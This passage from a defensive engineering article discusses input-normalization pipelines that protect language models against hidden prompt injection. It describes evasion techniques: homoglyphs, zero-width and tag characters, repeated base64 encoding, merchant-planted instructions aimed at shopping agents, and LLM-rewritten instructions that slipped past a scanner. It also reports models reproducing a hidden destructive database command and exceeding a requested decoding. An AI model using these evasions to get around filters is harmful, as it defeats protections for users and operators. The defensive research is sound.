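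Typography is another possible explanation. News websites often use curly quotation marks, while language models often produce straight ones. If normalization straightens them, human articles would change more than AI texts, including paraphrased ones. PIFE could then recognize the human articles by their punctuation. Bevendorff and colleagues describe removing page footers, chat phrases and other artifacts, but do not mention standardizing quotation marks. Running PIFE again without the difference measures, and then with standardized punctuation, would show which explanation is right.

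Until someone does this, the 82.6% is weak evidence that comparing raw and normalized text can expose paraphrases. The comparison is better suited to character-level attacks, but even there an attacker may adapt to it. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) showed this for image classifiers with altered images that the classifier misjudged the same way before and after simplification, which kept the difference score below the threshold. For text, an attacker can choose changes that normalization ignores, such as synonyms. Teja and colleagues say PIFE still needs testing against attacks that learn to minimize its difference measures.

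### Innocent differences

Normalization also changes text that nobody has tried to disguise. In Shill and Nandi's tests, normalizing with the full Unicode list of look-alikes changed 15% of the unaltered RAID texts. A university that treated any such change as suspicious would flag about 1,500 of every 10,000 similar undisguised texts.

The table gives some harmless examples and the Levenshtein distance for each.

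| Source of the difference | Raw text | Cleaning step | Result | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word processor that replaces three dots with one character | … | NFKC | ... | 3 |
| Joined letters copied from a PDF | ﬁle | NFKC | file | 2 |
| Unit of area | 10 m² | NFKC | 10 m2 | 1 |
| Russian word for "forty" | сорок | Shill and Nandi's table | Four Latin letters and a Cyrillic к | 4 |
| Order number from *SingGuard-NSFA* | A7B3D | Leetspeak table | AtBeD | 2 |

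Cleaning the five-letter Russian word with a table made for English changes four of its letters, or 80%. An operator should choose a table that suits the language and compare the difference between the raw and normalized text with what is usual for that language. Otherwise, the system would treat writing in Russian as evidence of tampering.

Text copied from a website or PDF can also contain invisible format characters. The detector in *ResumeShield*, which screens job applications, reports every kind, including the joiners that some languages and emoji need and the soft hyphen, which marks where a long word may break at the end of a line. An applicant can easily paste soft hyphens into a CV without knowing it.

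The way a system combines such findings matters too. *ResumeShield* gives each finding a weight w and starts with the largest as the risk score r. Each further finding then raises the score by

w × (1 − r) / 2

Suppose a soft hyphen has a weight of 0.2. One gives a risk score of 0.2 out of 1, and a second raises it to 0.28. If the software treated each occurrence as a separate finding, 20 soft hyphens would give a score of 0.89. Counting each type of character only once would keep the score at 0.2.

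A single distance score also does not show what kind of change occurred. One essay may differ from its normalized version by twelve curly apostrophes, and another by twelve Cyrillic letters inside English words. Both have a Levenshtein distance of 12, but only the second gives much reason to suspect tampering. A system can separate them by counting each type of change. PIFE's classifier also receives the raw text, so it could learn the distinction, but only if its training data include human texts that differ from their normalized versions for innocent reasons.

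## How to build a pipeline that keeps several views

Detectors that compare raw and normalized text need both copies, while keyword rules and most guard models work better on cleaned text alone. A pipeline can serve all of them by keeping the raw text and making a separate view for each purpose. It works in this order:

1. Store the bytes exactly as they arrived.
2. Decode the bytes into characters, and reject or mark any that are invalid.
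3. Make each view from the raw text with a named, versioned procedure.
4. Run manipulation detectors on the raw text, and content detectors on the normalized and decoded views.
5. Record which characters each procedure removed or replaced, and where.
6. Send the model only a view that the detectors have checked.

### From bytes to views

Each character should have only one byte sequence in UTF-8, but some older decoders also accepted longer ones. OWASP's *Codereview Data Validation*, a guide from the web security non-profit behind the Core Rule Set, gives the example of the full stop, which is normally the byte 2E. A lax decoder also reads the bytes C0 AE as a full stop, but a filter searching for 2E would miss them. The Software Engineering Institute reports that attackers used such sequences to get past security checks in Microsoft's IIS web server and other products. The Unicode standard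 now forbids decoders from interpreting these longer sequences. OWASP's *Canoncalization, locale and Unicode* recommends running security checks after UTF-8 decoding and verifying that the encoding is valid.

Some decoders insert U+FFFD in place of invalid bytes, while others drop the bytes. Sivonen (2018), in *Feedback related to taking security considerations into account in informative statements*, told the Unicode Consortium that dropping them is more dangerous than inserting U+FFFD or reporting an error. Dropping bytes can join the text on either side, as in the Java filter for tag characters. A strict pipeline therefore either rejects the message or inserts U+FFFD, and in both cases records the position of the invalid bytes.

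The pipeline should also specify the encoding whenever it passes text to another component. MITRE, a non-profit that maintains a catalogue of software weaknesses, warns that if a component has to infer the encoding, it may use a different one from the component that checked the text.

Kudo and Richardson's SentencePiece names its normalization rules and also lets developers supply their own in a table file. A security team can likewise call a procedure match_3 and store its look-alike table and Unicode version under that name. If the team later edits the table, it can call the new procedure match_4 so that an investigator can still run match_3 on an old message.

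*Institutional Books* (2026) describes software that cleans the text of scanned books at two levels. "Soft" normalization applies NFC and preserves everything a reader can see, including curly quotes, accents and joined letters. "Hard" normalization also applies NFKC, converts all quotation marks to ASCII and puts the text on one line. The software uses the hard version only to check whether two passages match, and never stores it or shows it to users. A security pipeline can use the same two levels, sending soft-normalized text to the model and hard-normalized text to the keyword rules.

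### The pipeline in pseudocode

```
function handle(bytes):
    id  = store_unchanged(bytes)
    raw = decode_utf8(bytes, on_error = "reject")

    model_view = model_2(raw)
    views      = [model_view, match_3(raw)]
    findings   = check_manipulation(raw)

    for text in decode_layers(model_view, max_depth = 3):
        findings += check_manipulation(text)
        views    += [text, match_3(text)]

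    for view in views:
        findings += check_content(view)

    record(id, findings, changes made by model_2 and match_3)

    if decide(findings) == "allow":
        send_to_model(model_view)
```

The procedure model_2 applies NFC, then deletes tag characters that aren't part of a valid flag emoji, as well as zero-width spaces between Latin letters. It keeps Persian joiners and Thai line-break hints. The more aggressive match_3 applies NFKC, deletes all format characters, replaces look-alike characters using a short table, and lowercases the result.

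The decoder starts from model_view because the model could decode that text itself. It could not start from the output of match_3, because lowercasing corrupts base64. Decoded text can also contain tricks, so the pipeline runs the manipulation detectors on it.

Suppose a customer asks an online shop, "Is the TeamMug [flag of England] in stock? Ref aGVsbG8=". The customer copied the product name from a web page that had a zero-width space between "Team" and "Mug" to let browsers break the line there. The reference is base64 for "hello". The message is 69 bytes long.

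| View | Content | Code points |
|---|---|---|
| Raw text | The message with its zero-width space and complete flag | 46 |
| model_2 | Is the TeamMug [flag of England] in stock? Ref aGVsbG8= | 45 |
| match_3 | is the teammug [black flag] in stock? ref agvsbg8= | 39 |
| Decoded | Is the TeamMug [flag of England] in stock? Ref hello | 42 |
| Decoded, then match_3 | is the teammug [black flag] in stock? ref hello | 36 |

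The manipulation detector reports one zero-width space inside an English word. It ignores the six tag characters because they belong to a valid flag. The content detectors find nothing. The pipeline records that model_2 removed U+200B from position 12 and that match_3 also removed the tag characters from positions 18 to 23. A single zero-width space is weak evidence, so the pipeline allows the message and sends the model the 45-character view.

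### Which parts have been tested

*Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) recommends several parts of this design. It proposes "dual-view checks", which compare the raw bytes with the normalized text and raise an alarm if normalization removed control or format characters. It also recommends logging every code point that normalization drops or changes, requiring approval if risky characters appear near code or database queries, and running tokenizer parity tests.

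His experiments do not measure how well these proposals work. In the most relevant experiment, he gave three models a destructive database command with invisible zero-width characters between the words and asked them to put it in a data field. Only Gemini 2.0 Flash reproduced the invisible characters exactly, in 7 of 100 trials, but the models wrote the command without them in 40 to 100 of 100 trials. Removing invisible characters therefore does not make an instruction harmless, so a content detector still has to read the cleaned text.

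Another of Schwarz's experiments supports checking decoded text. He encoded a harmless German instruction to tell the user about the risks of wheat beer in base64 and presented it as a riddle. Each of the three models decoded it in at least 99 of 100 trials. In 8 to 35 trials, depending on the model, they also went beyond the requested decoding. When he presented the same string as code to analyse, none of them did so in 300 trials. These were 2025 models, so the rates are a poor guide to current ones, but the difference shows that the surrounding words matter. The decoded view in the example therefore keeps "hello" inside the customer's question instead of sending the word by itself to the detectors.

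### Checking again after each layer of decoding

An attacker can encode text more than once. The string "YUdWc2JHOD0=" decodes to "aGVsbG8=", which decodes to "hello". A detector that reads the text after only one round of decoding would miss the word.

*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) reports this problem in a scanner for AP2, Google's protocol for software agents that shop and pay on a person's behalf. A dishonest merchant can put instructions to the agent in a product description. The scanner compares the description with harmless examples, searches it for 13 patterns, and looks for suspicious combinations such as two email addresses near a payment-related verb.

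It caught instructions disguised with homoglyphs, zero-width characters, full-width letters or HTML entities. It missed instructions in base64 or URL encoding, and caught only some of those split across several fields. Louck and colleagues suggest decoding the text repeatedly until it stops changing and scanning it again at every level. They have not built this extension or tested text with several layers of encoding.

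Scanning every level matters because decoding can also destroy evidence. The word "password" is valid base64, so a decoder that decodes any valid base64 would turn it into six meaningless bytes. A keyword rule applied only to the final result would miss it. ModSecurity's multiMatch checks intermediate versions for the same reason.

MITRE advises against decoding the same input twice because the extra round can create dangerous text after a check. Repeated decoding is consistent with this advice if the pipeline uses it only to make copies for detectors. The text it forwards should be decoded no more than the application requires.

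The decoder also needs limits on depth and size, because a small compressed file can expand to an enormous one. If the decoder reaches a limit, the pipeline should report this as a finding rather than treat the unread remainder as safe.

Pattern checks on extra views add little delay. Half of the AP2 scanner's pattern searches took 0.21 milliseconds or less on a laptop, while a call to a language model takes hundreds of milliseconds or more. A guard model adds more delay because each view requires another call. An operator can run keyword rules on every view and the guard only on the model's view and any decoded text, skipping duplicates.

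### False alarms from combined detectors

The AP2 scanner blocked none of the 1,000 harmless shopping carts that Louck and colleagues used for calibration. But it blocked 6 of 50 harmless texts that they had deliberately varied, a false-positive rate of 12%. With so few texts, the true rate for similar material could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 24%.

Two of the six false alarms came from policy text in Hebrew. One of the scanner's patterns matches Hebrew words meaning "must" and "regulation", which a shop's returns policy may well contain. Two more came from code that appeared with payment-related verbs, as it might in a developer guide. The last two came from tutorials with numbered steps.

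Louck and colleagues suggest tuning the patterns for each language, requiring a term specific to AP2, and exempting known documentation sites. They expect these changes to lower the rate to about 2% or less on real merchants' text, but have not measured this. A service should test its own detectors on every language and kind of text it accepts, because good results on product descriptions did not carry over to policies and code.

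False alarms also add up when several detectors can each block a message. Suppose a service has four detectors, each with a 1% FPR. The highest possible total occurs when they never flag the same harmless message:

1% + 1% + 1% + 1% = 4%

If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one flags a harmless message is

1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 3.9%

If four detectors each flag 1% of harmless messages, the number blocked depends on how much their flags overlap. Out of a million harmless messages a day, the pipeline blocks 40,000 if no two detectors flag the same message, about 39,400 if their errors are independent, and 10,000 if all four flag exactly the same messages. Real detectors probably fall between the extremes, since one unusual message, such as a Hebrew policy with code in it, can trigger several of them.

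As with multiMatch, extra views further raise the upper limit on the total false positive rate. If each of the four detectors ran on three views with a 1% false positive rate on each, the total could reach 12%, though it should be much lower in practice because the views of an ordinary message are nearly identical.

The service could keep the total false positive rate to 1% by setting each detector's threshold for a rate of 0.25%, but each detector would then miss more attacks. The scanner built by Louck and colleagues always uses the most severe verdict. They prove that adding a detector to it can therefore never reduce detection, and the same reasoning shows that adding one can never reduce false alarms.

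### Scores and review instead of blocking

A service can add up evidence before it decides, as the Core Rule Set does. Suppose it blocks a message only if at least two of the four detectors flag it. If their errors are independent, it blocks about 590 in a million harmless messages (0.06%). At worst, it blocks 20,000 (2%), because the four detectors raise at most 40,000 false alarms between them and each blocked message needs at least two.

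Simple voting lets through an attack that only one detector catches, so it suits weak signals better than strong ones. A long instruction in tag characters should be enough to block a message by itself, while soft hyphens should count for little, however many there are.

Having people review every message with a single alarm would be expensive. If errors are independent, a service that receives a million harmless messages a day would see exactly one alarm on about 38,800 of them. At 30 seconds each, reviewing those would take about 323 hours a day, or some 40 people working eight-hour shifts. The service could instead send these messages to a slower, more accurate model and ask a person to review only the highest-scoring ones.

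The pipeline could also let a suspicious message through but limit what the model can do with it. The shop's assistant might still answer a question about stock, but need the customer's approval before issuing a refund. Such limits matter most when the attack is in plain language, because no cleaning step will expose it. When Louck and colleagues had language models rewrite malicious instructions to avoid the AP2 scanner, 79% of the rewritten instructions meant to change a shopping cart got past it. They therefore treat the scanner as a secondary defence, and their main defence compares the signed cart with the products and prices that the merchant displayed.

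### The case for cleaning once

The alternative design cleans each message once on arrival, discards the original and passes the cleaned text to every component. It is simpler to build and test. The guard and the model receive the same text, so an attacker cannot exploit a difference between their views unless their tokenizers introduce one.

Security guidance has long favoured cleaning input before checking it. MITRE's *CWE-180* defines the weakness of validating input before converting it to its canonical, or standard, form. In its example, a program accepts any file path that begins with "/safe_dir/" and then simplifies the path. An attacker can enter "/safe_dir/../", which passes the check, but the two dots mean "go up one folder", so the simplified path leads out of the permitted folder. The corrected program simplifies the path before checking it.

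SEI's rules for Java and OpenSSF's *pyscg-0044*, a guide for Python programmers, recommend the same order. Black Hat's *Lost In Translation* (2025), a conference talk on Unicode attacks, advises developers to normalize before applying security logic and to check which normalization forms their systems use. STIG Viewer's *V 222605* (2025) reproduces a US Defense Department rule requiring applications to convert all input to a canonical form before any authorization decision. The rule's wording nearly matches that of OWASP's older guide, so the two are not independent endorsements.

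Consistent normalization can improve accuracy as well as security. *Don't Touch My Diacritics* (2024) describes a collection of Hindi text that encoded the same letters in different ways. Applying NFKC to both the training and test data raised a grammar parser's score slightly, from 87.09 to 87.38, without any change to the parser.

In the same paper, when the researchers removed the diacritics from an Arabic sample, multilingual BERT's tokenizer replaced three words with the unknown token. A single cleaned view has to suit every component, so a step that helps a keyword rule can damage the model's input. Keeping only that view also discards the evidence that manipulation detectors need.

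Keeping the raw text does not introduce CWE-180, the weakness in which a program approves input in its raw form and then changes it. In the multi-view pipeline, a check on raw text can raise suspicion about a message but can never approve it by itself. The content detectors still have to check the view that the model will receive.

The two designs can also be combined. The pipeline first runs manipulation detectors on the raw text and saves their findings. It then cleans the text once, runs the content detectors on the result and sends that same text to the model. This preserves the evidence of tampering and prevents a mismatch between the text the content detectors check and the text the model receives. The cleaning still has to be light enough that the model can use the text, so a keyword rule may need to lowercase letters or replace look-alike characters in its own private copy.

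| Setting | Suitable design | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| User names and file paths | Clean once and reject anything outside a permitted set | The text is short, and a user can choose another name |
| Small chat service in one language | Check the raw text, then share one cleaned view | The team has few components to keep consistent |
| Email or public chat in many languages | Keep several views | Keyword rules need heavier cleaning than the text can bear |
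| University checking essays | Keep the raw text and a cleaned view | Authorship and tampering are separate questions |

A developer training a classifier faces a related choice, and the experiments with DeBERTa favoured raw training data with normalized text at inference.

### Logs and privacy

A useful log entry gives the message's identifier, each code point that a procedure changed and its position, and the procedure's version. A count alone is less useful because "Removed 12 format characters" could describe two English flag emojis or a short hidden instruction.

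Raw messages often contain names, addresses and other private information, so storing them all creates a new risk. An operator can encrypt them, restrict who may read them and delete most of them after a short period, such as 30 days. It can keep flagged messages longer if investigators need them. Log entries about removed characters can usually be kept longer because they contain less of the message.

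But if an instruction is written entirely in tag characters, preprocessing removes all of it, so a full list of the removed characters is a copy of the instruction. The same applies to private information hidden this way. The operator should therefore protect long runs of removed characters as carefully as the message itself.

A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file, can later show whether a copy matches the original. Louck and colleagues store one for every model response in their experiments. A hash cannot restore a deleted message. An ordinary hash also does not fully hide a short message, because someone can hash likely guesses and compare the results. A keyed hash, which is computed from the message and a number, prevents this as long as the number stays secret.

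### Displaying invisible characters safely

Schwarz also recommends displaying invisible characters as codes, so the shop's log would show "Team[U+200B]Mug". The log should show all invisible characters this way, because the reviewer cannot know in advance which ones matter.

Software for ordinary readers has to be more selective, or it would fill Persian text and emoji with codes. In *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant*, Freytag, Davis and Scherer (2026) proposed rules for recognizing misplaced invisible characters, such as a tag character outside a valid flag emoji, a variation selector with no suitable character before it, or two zero-width joiners in a row. They wanted software to display these with the symbol for a missing character instead of ignoring them. They also mentioned a "Show Hidden" option for displaying all invisible characters.

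The proposal was for Unicode 18.0, and the Unicode Consortium's *BETA Unicode® 18.0.0* confirms that the draft revised the relevant text. The proposed rules would not mark the zero-width space in "TeamMug", since a single one can be legitimate, so a reviewer who relied on a reader's display would miss it.

Variation selectors and private-use characters (code points that Unicode leaves for organizations to define) need checking as well as format characters. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense lists all three in its copy of the ATT&CK catalogue of attack techniques. A log viewer that marks only format characters would miss the other two.

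### Tests to run on every change

An update to a Unicode library, look-alike table, tokenizer or guard model can change the input a detector receives, even if no one edits the detector. The team should therefore send test messages through the whole pipeline as well as test each part separately. A manipulation detector may still pass its own tests after someone moves a cleaning step in front of it.

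| Test | Example | Passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Raw storage | A message with a decomposed é | The stored bytes match the original bytes |
| Evidence | English words with Cyrillic letters | The manipulation detector raises a finding in the full pipeline |
| Matching | A test keyword in full-width letters | The keyword rule matches it |
| Legitimate text | Persian, Thai, code and the flag of Wales | The model's view keeps the meaning, and no detector blocks it |
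| Repeated cleaning | The output of model_2 | Running model_2 again changes nothing |
| Decoding | A harmless keyword encoded twice | The detector finds it, and the model's copy stays encoded |
| Tokenizer parity | One unusual character per string | The guard loses nothing that the model receives |

The repeated-cleaning test would catch a filter that deletes one tag character and creates another. It has to run on awkward input as well as ordinary sentences, because most text passes such tests.

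The parity test should include é both as a single code point and as e followed by a combining accent. *TokSuite* (2025), a study of how the choice of tokenizer affects language models, notes that a tokenizer without normalization may have a separate token for each. A test with only the single-code-point version would not reveal that another tokenizer treats the two as the same.

The team should also measure the false positive rate of each detector, and of the whole pipeline, on a fixed set of harmless messages. It should report the results separately for each language and type of text. Otherwise, if most of the messages are in English, the overall rate could hide the fact that a detector blocks a third of the Hebrew ones.

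Louck and colleagues released 1,544 test scenarios for AP2, including 1,050 harmless ones, so that the protocol's maintainers can test each new version of its sample agents before release. Running the 1,440 core scenarios on eight models cost $7.35. They label each round of scenarios and do not change it after publication, so results from different dates are comparable. Because the scenarios are public, developers may train models on them, and good scores would then no longer show how a model handles new attacks. If that starts to happen, Louck and colleagues plan to keep the labels of a later round secret. A company can likewise withhold some of its test messages from the people who tune its detectors.
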